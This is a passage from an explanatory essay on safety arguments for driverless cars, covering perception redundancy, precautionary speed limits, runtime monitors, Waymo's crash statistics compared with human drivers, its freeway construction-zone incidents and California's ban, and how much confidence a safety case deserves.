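### Errors in perception

The RSS proof assumes the car knows the position and speed of every visible road user. If the detector misses one, the car cannot calculate its distance. Even a brief error can matter. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) warns that a sudden drop in the estimated probability of an object might make the car stop braking too early.

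Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to close this gap with three separately engineered sensing systems, which vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the highest probability that any one system misses a danger, and assume the same limit for reporting a danger that doesn't exist. They also assume that two systems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as independent systems would. Three pairs of systems can fail together in two ways, so the probability of a wrong vote is at most

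6cp².

Their target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If c is 1, each system may make a mistake of each kind about once every 77,000 hours, so they conclude that around 10⁵ hours of recordings are enough, instead of 10⁹. If c is 100, each system must make mistakes a tenth as often, and the test takes ten times as long.

The RSS paper gives reasons to expect a small c but no measurement of it. Radar works in bad weather but has trouble with irrelevant metal objects, which seldom confuse a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, but according to the paper it should make cameras miss objects and lidars report objects that aren't there. These are plausible reasons for using different sensors. But measuring c requires counting joint errors, which takes about as much driving as testing the whole system, as the earlier section on redundancy showed. RSS can therefore support a strong claim about a learned planner,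 but a learned pedestrian detector needs as much evidence with the rules as without them.

### Precautionary safety

Developers can also accept that perception fails at some rate, and choose speeds and distances that keep the resulting harm acceptably low. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) bases a safety case on this idea, called precautionary safety. It uses the risk norm of Warg and colleagues, which sets a maximum frequency for each class of accident. While driving, the car estimates how likely each class of accident is at its planned speed and distance, and drives more cautiously if the estimate exceeds the norm.

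Krook and colleagues give illustrative figures for pedestrians. A collision below 10 km/h may happen once in 100,000 hours. Each further 10 km/h makes the limit ten times stricter, up to one collision in a billion hours above 40 km/h. On an urban road with a speed of 50 km/h, they assume that the car encounters a pedestrian on the road once in 1,000 hours. For simplicity, suppose the car either stops in time or doesn't react at all and hits the person at full speed. The norm then limits its speed as follows:

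| Encounters in which the car doesn't react | Time between collisions | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million hours | Below 20 km/h |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million hours | Below 30 km/h |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million hours | Below 40 km/h |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 50 km/h |

To use this table, engineers need to know how often the car fails to react, but not why. Failures caused by a dirty lens, dark clothing or an unforeseen costume all count towards the same rate. A car whose detector fails in 2 of 400 encounters, like the one in the earlier test-set example, would have to stay below 10 km/h.

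The other input is how often people step onto the road, so the permitted speeds would be lower near a school, where this happens more often. Developers can collect these data before the car exists, from ordinary traffic and crash statistics. Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect this to give a good limit on the frequency of unseen rare events, though some risk will remain from events that have yet to happen.

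Precautionary safety treats hidden pedestrians more realistically than RSS does, because it can account for how often they run into the road. *Automated Driving Safety*, a 2021 conference paper, uses similar reasoning. Even safe drivers don't drive as cautiously as they could, because they weigh the risk of someone running out against the flow of traffic. The paper proposes making this trade-off explicit and deriving it from an acceptance criterion.

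More caution can also create other risks. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) simulates a pedestrian crossing the road while another vehicle follows the automated car. Braking harder protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely, so the risk estimate has to include both effects.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the RSS distance to the conditions. It uses the road's grip to calculate how hard the car can brake, then adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. On a snowy road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car can brake at about 3 m/s², so the distance before any margin is the 125 metres from the earlier example. But if the system reports the snowy road as dry, with a coefficient of 0.8, the formula uses a braking rate of almost 8 m/s² and gives only about 22 metres.

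Gyllenhammar and colleagues say that reliably estimating what the sensors, perception and vehicle can do is still an open research problem. They have yet to show that the method works for all types of accident and for a complete driving system. For the learned parts, they refer to the 2017 argument by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann and say the task is still challenging. So precautionary safety reduces the harm from a learned function's errors, but still needs an argument for how often those errors happen.

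### Checks while the car is driving

Runtime checks detect signs that the car's perception or its assumptions are wrong. The simplest checks compare sensor readings with one another and with what is physically possible. If the radar reports a large object 30 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong. A pedestrian whom the car has tracked for two seconds can't vanish within a tenth of a second, so if the detection disappears, the software can assume for a while that the person is still there. This helps against brief errors but not if every sensor misses the person from the start.

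Another kind of check, called out-of-distribution detection, looks for unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) covers its use in safety cases. One method compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images, and raises an alarm if even the nearest are far away. However, unfamiliar images aren't always the ones an object detector gets wrong. It may find a person in a strange costume but miss someone in an ordinary street scene. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) more directly addresses when a detector misses safety-critical objects.

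False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a runtime monitor. In an invented example, one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar and dangerous, and one in ten of these would cause a severe injury. A monitor detects 95 per cent of them but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of all other encounters. In a million encounters, it detects 95 dangerous ones and gives about 10,000 false alarms. If the car stops abruptly at every alarm, it prevents at most 9.5 severe injuries. But if one unnecessary stop in 1,000 causes a severe rear-end collision, the false alarms cause about 10 such collisions, and the monitor makes the car slightly more dangerous.

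The result changes if the car slows down gently instead. Suppose this prevents half as many injuries, but one false alarm in 100,000 causes an injury. The monitor then prevents about 4.7 severe injuries and causes 0.1. Developers therefore have to choose the car's response together with the alarm threshold.

A monitor may also fail together with the function it checks, especially if it uses the same camera or the same network's internal values. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the misses in tests with blurred images. Developers might expect one undetected miss in 10,000 pedestrians. But if half the misses on the road involve people who blend into the background, and the monitor catches only 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest, one pedestrian in 2,000 goes undetected, five times the expected rate.

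Other monitors check the assumptions in the safety case. A car can measure its speed and detect dirt on its lenses, but it may be able to measure how slippery the road is only when it brakes. It can't measure the brakes of the vehicle ahead. The assumed rate at which pedestrians step out is statistical, and no single car can check it during a journey. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want developers to check such assumptions with data from the whole fleet and update the models.

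A car also has to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles this when there is no driver. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose trigger conditions that warn the car in advance, but concede that these will sometimes fail and the car will end up outside the domain. Weather can easily cause this, because a street can flood after a car has set off. Several Waymo robotaxis stalled in San Francisco in November 2026 when water rose as high as three feet in places, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

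### When the car has no safe place to stop

If a check fails and no driver can take over, the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. This usually means slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the car may still obstruct others and that stopping doesn't necessarily make it safe.

Suppose a car with a blinded camera stops in a motorway lane just after a bend. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If the bend hides the stopped car until it is 90 metres away, the driver hits it at 68 km/h. It may be safer for the car with the blinded camera to drive on slowly to the next exit, but its remaining sensors have to be good enough for that drive. Even pulling over requires perception, because the car has to find an empty place and check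 that nobody is in the way.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. This manoeuvre was meant to reduce the risk but added to her injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permits. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025) uses the case to argue that developers need sufficient confidence and fallback strategies before release.

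Waiting in place isn't always a stable solution either. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling robotaxis ran out of charge in holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours. The Motor1 article *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who was stuck behind two robotaxis at a junction for 50 minutes and finally called the police. Developers therefore can't count every stop as safe, and need to estimate how often the car stops, where, and what happens next.

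### Restricting the operational design domain

If developers can't make the argument for some roads or conditions, they can exclude them. This is easiest for fixed features such as motorways, which a map can mark. It is much harder for temporary ones, such as places where the police stop traffic, because no map can mark them in advance. On 6 November 2026, Californian police held up traffic on a freeway while they cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a robotaxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. A car could keep every RSS distance while doing this, because the rules don't cover what the police want.

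Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California instead banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways altogether that month after a string of incidents, and that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide. This removes police traffic breaks on freeways from the domain, but robotaxi passengers now travel on other roads. In Krook and colleagues' assumed figures, a car encounters a pedestrian on the road 10,000 times as often on a 50 km/h urban road as on a 100 km/h motorway. Collisions at lower speeds are less severe, but developers can't assume that a smaller domain makes each journey safer.

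Leaving the domain also has a risk of its own. The earlier example of a car that is dangerous only in fog had an overall rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, twice the traffic-jam benchmark. Suppose the developers exclude fog, but the car fails to recognise it in a tenth of foggy hours. It also has to stop because of fog once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 causes a severe injury. The new rate is

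3 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This is just below the benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, but well above the limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ that results from applying a safety factor of two. Most of the remaining risk comes from the stops. The developers could avoid many of them by not starting journeys when fog is forecast, but they would then cancel some journeys on days that turn out clear.

A small domain also conflicts with the commercial aim of driving in more places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is expanding to 15 US cities and beyond, and that its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. Each new city can differ in how often pedestrians step out, how slippery the roads get and where a car can stop, so developers have to recheck their assumptions about these conditions before relying on the existing safety argument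 there.

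## What large driverless fleets have shown so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published percentages and differences correspond to these numbers:

| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
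|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction in injury crashes is 79 to 85 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the interval is 85 to 99 per cent, which is wider because there were only three.

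Waymo avoided more injury crashes at junctions than in any other situation. It had 15 crashes with other vehicles there instead of an expected 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. Rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, were only 48 per cent below the expected number, with 88 instead of 169.

### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo's researchers published its method in peer-reviewed papers, mainly Scanlon and colleagues (2024) and Kusano and colleagues (2025). They divide the number of crashes in police records by the distance people drove in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The reductions of 82 and 95 per cent therefore apply to ordinary streets.

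The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles.

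Waymo also corrects the human crash rate for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. This raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

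Another adjustment accounts for where the robotaxis drive. In a hypothetical city, people have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. They drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, so their average is three. If robotaxis drive three-quarters of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is five. A fleet with one injury crash per million miles is then 80 per cent below the benchmark instead of 67 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on good local data. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because it has only annual figures for how far people drive in each place.

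Waymo counts a crash only if something touched the robotaxi while it was in traffic. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count. Police statistics also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The comparison with human drivers is therefore fair as long as robotaxis cause such crashes no more often than people do, but it can't show whether they do.

### The insurance institute's study

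The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers had to deal with a mismatch in reporting. Companies had to report even very minor incidents to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside as it enters a car park, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported.

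Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that the researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a deployed airbag as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene.

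IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo had 89 of them, including 64 without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate is 68 per cent lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76 per cent that accounts only for chance in the 64 crashes. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

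The classification involved judgement, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, the robotaxis would have had 203 reportable crashes, more than three times as many as the researchers found. But the study isn't fully independent, because the mileage figures come from Waymo.

The results differed between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited service in Austin in 2024, so there were few crashes. If the robotaxis had five crashes where human drivers would have had 4.8, the excess would be 4 per cent, but the confidence interval would run from 66 per cent lower than the human rate to more than twice as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury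 crashes, compared with 68 expected at the human rate. The early Austin result was probably chance, although the two studies measure different outcomes.

The San Francisco results are harder to explain. Waymo claims a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found a 35 per cent reduction in all reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. If people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes to the police than people elsewhere, the human crash rate will appear lower than it is.

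Comparable crash rates aren't available for other operators because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes in the study period and Zoox had 10, including any with a safety driver on board. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, people would have that many crashes in about 12 million and 2.5 million miles, so each company did better than people only if it drove further than that. Waymo's results don't show whether they did, since other companies use different software, sensors and procedures.

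### Objections to the comparisons

Some critics accept that Waymo's crash rate is low but question what can be concluded from it. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a different system from the one now on the road. Koopman has made the same objection. The zero-failure rule assumes that the software doesn't change, and the objection is that a fleet in service doesn't meet this assumption.

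Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology when they study it, and that it assesses every release before using it. Waymo reported an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes after 170 million miles and the same reduction after 271 million, so the reduction over the latest 100 million miles must have been about 81 to 83 per cent. There is no sign in these figures that updates have gradually made the fleet less safe.

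A single bad release could still go unnoticed. Suppose one version had injury crashes at the human rate and stayed on the road for a week, during which the fleet drove 4 million miles. It would have about 15 injury crashes instead of the usual three, but the cumulative reduction would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one crash with a serious injury or death over the same distance, so counting those crashes probably wouldn't expose the problem either. The comparison is therefore good evidence about Waymo's development process over several years but weak evidence about its latest version.

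Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore provide little evidence about safety on country roads, or in snow, since none of the five areas gets much. This doesn't make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the human figures come from the same areas.

The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo can't be compared with sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 90 per cent lower than for recent models driven by people and 92 per cent lower than for all cars driven by people. The age of people's cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

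Robotaxis also drive some of their miles with no one inside to injure. Waymo points out that empty cars can still injure other people and that airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the robotaxi, fell by as much as injury crashes. Under the extreme assumption that half the miles were empty and an empty car could never be in an injury crash, the rate for occupied cars would be 1.35 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 64 per cent below the human rate.

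Koopman and Reimer point to the remote staff who help when a car is stuck. Waymo replies that its crash figures already include the effect of this help. That makes the figures suitable for judging whether the service is safer than human drivers, but they cannot show how safe the learned functions would be without the staff. They may also stop applying if the fleet grows faster than the number of staff, or if a city-wide problem leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

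Teoh and colleagues found that robotaxis were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than human drivers and ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often. Some critics suspect that robotaxis shift risk to others by braking or stopping unexpectedly. These results count against a large effect of this kind, since it should lead other drivers to hit robotaxis from behind more often, but they don't rule one out in crashes without contact with the robotaxi.

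Waymo's performance has carried over well between cities so far. Its injury crash rates in its five areas lie between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, although the human benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Whether the record will hold in new cities is the hardest question to answer in advance. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, and the first results from the newest ones are weak evidence. In the Atlanta area, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or death over 8.6 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none.

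### Deaths

Three crashes with serious injury or death instead of 58 don't show whether the robotaxis also kill fewer people, because deaths are much rarer. At the US rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, since it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. But fatal crashes belong to the category of serious injury or death, so there can have been at most three among the crashes it has classified. (It lists crashes as unknown if it has not obtained the police report.) Assuming one death per fatal crash, the possible results are:

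| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95 per cent interval per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.66 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 3.23 |

All four intervals include the human rate of 1.09, so the mileage doesn't yet support a claim that the robotaxis cause fewer deaths. Even with no deaths, the fleet would have been about 4 million miles short of the 275 million RAND calculated.

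The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It dates from 2013, includes freeways and country roads, and counts deaths per mile, while Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in crashes. The local rate of fatal crashes on city streets could be higher or lower.

The fleet could reach a clear result fairly soon. It drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If one death had occurred by June and none followed, the upper end of the interval would fall below 1.09 at about 511 million miles, which the fleet would reach in a little over a year at that pace. With three deaths by June and none afterwards, the upper end would fall below 1.09 at about 804 million miles.

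Waymo offers other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Speeding, drunk driving and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and its software avoids all three. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the collision, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate likely, but the evidence comes from the company's own simulation. The large reduction in serious injuries also supports a lower death rate, but it isn't conclusive, because Waymo's death rate would be about the same as the human one if all three of its most severe crashes had been fatal.

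### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo already had a good average safety record when its cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of the first incidents. On 11 April 2026, one robotaxi drove past signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

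On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. It planned to introduce software that would keep the cars out of construction zones and detect when they were inside one, along with additional operating procedures.

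KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo resumed freeway service in late July in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past the police traffic break on Interstate 280 described in the previous section. A Waymo spokesperson told Sataua that neither incident caused an injury or a collision.

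California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways starting 11 November. A department spokesman told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. He said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed incidents in May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Its service on ordinary streets continued.

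To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The nationwide pause was still in place on 20 November (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*).

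### How both results can be true

Waymo's average and the DMV's finding are compatible. The simplest reason is that the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so events in a closed freeway lane can't affect it.

Including freeways would hardly change the average. There were 16 incursions into construction zones on the four dates in April, May and November. If one incursion in 20 seriously injured a worker, the expected harm would be 0.8 serious crashes, which would raise Waymo's total from 3 to 3.8 and lower the reduction from 95 to 93 per cent. The same 0.8 crashes could add greatly to the risk for the few people who work in those lanes. This is close to the case Burton described in 2020, of a car that is safer on average but more dangerous to motorway construction workers.

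Nobody was hurt in the three November incursions, but this is weak evidence that incursions are harmless. Even if the three were independent, the result would be compatible with injuries in up to 63 per cent of cases. The incidents also do not prove that robotaxis enter construction zones more often than human drivers do, since that would require rates for both. The DMV based its decision on the fact that the incidents recurred after corrective action, which requires no comparison with human drivers.

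These repeated failures also affect how developers can argue that residual risk is low. By April at the latest, a closed freeway lane was a known hazardous scenario. The cars failed in it again after Waymo changed how they respond to closures, and once more after the recall. The false assumption was that the corrections worked for every kind of closure. The cars drove past signs in Phoenix and between cones in the Bay Area.

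The 16 incursions also happened on only four days, and up to seven cars made the error on the same day. Robotaxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas one inattentive human driver doesn't make the next one inattentive. For the same reason, a thousand robotaxis passing one closure correctly is weaker evidence than a thousand independent tests would be.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the corrected software enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test it on about 3,000 different, representative closures without it entering any. Driving another 100 million miles on city streets would not add to that count. Waymo can collect some of the closures on the road with specialists behind the wheel and stage others on a test track, as long as the staged ones vary as much as real ones do.

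## How much confidence the whole argument deserves, and who decides

Waymo twice wrongly assumed that its corrections would keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Any safety case can contain a false assumption like this. Its risk figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so whoever decides on a release also has to judge how likely the argument is to be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

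Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this doubt affects estimates for very unlikely catastrophes. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the probability of harm X if argument A is sound. In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

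The same formula works for rates. Suppose a safety case claims 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a key assumption is false and the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

eleven times the claimed rate. The doubt accounts for 91 per cent of it. If the developers improved the car until they could claim 10⁻⁹, the expected rate would still be about 10⁻⁶. Halving the doubt would bring it down to 6 × 10⁻⁷. To get below the traffic-jam benchmark of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, they would have to reduce the doubt to about one in 2,000.

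No fleet would have the expected rate. The cars all run the same software, so if the assumption is false, it is probably false for all of them. Over 20 million hours, a fleet would severely injure two people at the claimed rate and 2,000 at the higher rate.

It is hard to say where a figure like 1 per cent should come from. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues also suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For a car, the theory might be that harmful events follow a Poisson distribution, and the model might be BMW's graph of causes. If each of the three parts has a 99.5 per cent chance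 of being adequate given the others, the chance that all three are adequate is about 98.5 per cent.

These error rates are a reason not to treat the doubt as zero, but they don't establish a figure of 1 per cent for a car, because they come from other fields. A developer could get a more relevant figure by counting how many of its own earlier safety claims turned out to be false, including claims that a correction had worked.

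A flawed argument could also mean that the car is safer than claimed, but this possibility hardly affects the expected rate. If the true rate were zero whenever the assumption was false, the expected rate would fall by 1 per cent, whereas in the example above it rises elevenfold.

No argument can remove the doubt completely, but Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces it. Suppose one team calculates the risk from component failure rates and another estimates it from crash data, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the expected rate falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. But redundant arguments, like redundant sensors, can fail from a common cause. If both teams use the same mistaken figure for how often people step into the road, they are more likely to both be wrong. If the second team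 is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the expected rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. The earlier detector had to find at least 98 per cent of pedestrians, and it found 99.5 per cent of those in 40,000 test images. A reviewer could doubt the evidence because the labellers may have skipped people behind parked cars. The reviewer could also doubt the inference because the images come from only 400 video clips, or doubt the claim itself because a recording shows that the car missed several people in fog.

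Developers can respond to a defeater by getting better evidence, by weakening the claim (for example, to exclude fog) or by showing that the defeater is mistaken. If a second team relabels 2,000 images and finds that the original labels missed almost nobody, there is much less reason to doubt those labels.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this search a central part of their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen ordinary safety cases work poorly for autonomous systems that use machine learning. They want the sub-claims to imply the claim above them by strict logic, with weaker, inductive steps only where these are unavoidable. If an inference needs a further assumption, the developers have to write it down as a side claim. The 2017 argument by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann would need side claims that the list of causes is complete and that the combined remaining risk is low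 enough. A reviewer can then ask for evidence that both are true.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how developers can look for defeaters systematically by writing counterclaims, and sometimes a whole counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. It cites Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They would instead consider how well the evidence and logic support the claims, which defeaters people have raised and resolved, and which doubts remain. Someone has to accept the remaining doubts knowingly and record that decision.

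Assurance 2.0 can also attach probabilities to claims and carry them up through the argument. Suppose a top claim depends on 20 sub-claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 18 per cent if they are independent, and could be as high as 20 per cent if they are not. Using that chance in the formula for the expected rate would rule out almost any car, even though many of the sub-claims might do little harm if false.

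According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Graydon and Holloway found that methods for quantifying confidence can produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid this, because it is conservative and applies probabilities only to cases that reviewers have already judged sound. But they also say that the absolute values for higher-level claims mean little, and recommend using them only for comparisons. So the method can help developers decide which doubt to work on next, but it doesn't give them a trustworthy value for the 1 per cent.

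### How Waymo judges its own case

Waymo's method, which Favaro and colleagues published in 2023, includes a Case Credibility Assessment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes this as a check on whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria in several layers, including the car's driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. It then checks whether the criteria cover a minimum set of topics. This could reveal that relying on an average injury rate might hide harm to road workers.

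The method also covers the time after release. Waymo treats safety first as something that emerges during development, then as a prediction that is acceptable at release, and finally as confidence that grows in service. Waymo can then compare its prediction with what happens on the road.

Waymo makes its own release decisions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a Safety Board of executives from the company's safety, engineering and product teams, who resolve safety issues. Each release decision covers a specific version of the system, vehicle and operational design domain. Waymo combines the results of all its safety methods with "careful safety and engineering judgment" and approves the release if it finds no unreasonable risk.

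This internal process is sensible and involves the people with the most detailed knowledge. But the same company chooses the criteria, collects the evidence, judges its credibility and earns money from the release. An internal check can find many mistakes, but it isn't the independent second argument that Ord and colleagues have in mind.

### Confirmation bias and independent review

*The Open Safety Case Framework* traces safety cases to British rules from the 1980s that required chemical plants to explain in writing how they controlled their major hazards. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the experiment on separately written programs, has long criticised safety cases. In her view, people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them look for ways the system could cause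 harm.

Critics' best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise, and they missed serious design flaws. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of good miles could easily make the same mistake.

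Britain kept its military safety cases but reformed them. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, emphasises the argument itself and distinguishes the safety case from the report that summarises it. Explicit arguments are worth keeping because engineers who have no safety case still make assumptions, and reviewers then have more trouble finding them.

UL 4600 is meant to counter the bias with long lists of hazards, mistakes and topics that developers have to consider, and it requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that the safety case must cover infrastructure and company processes as well as the vehicle, with guidance on test tools and safety culture. The lists remind developers of topics they might forget, but they can't include a hazard that nobody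 has thought of.

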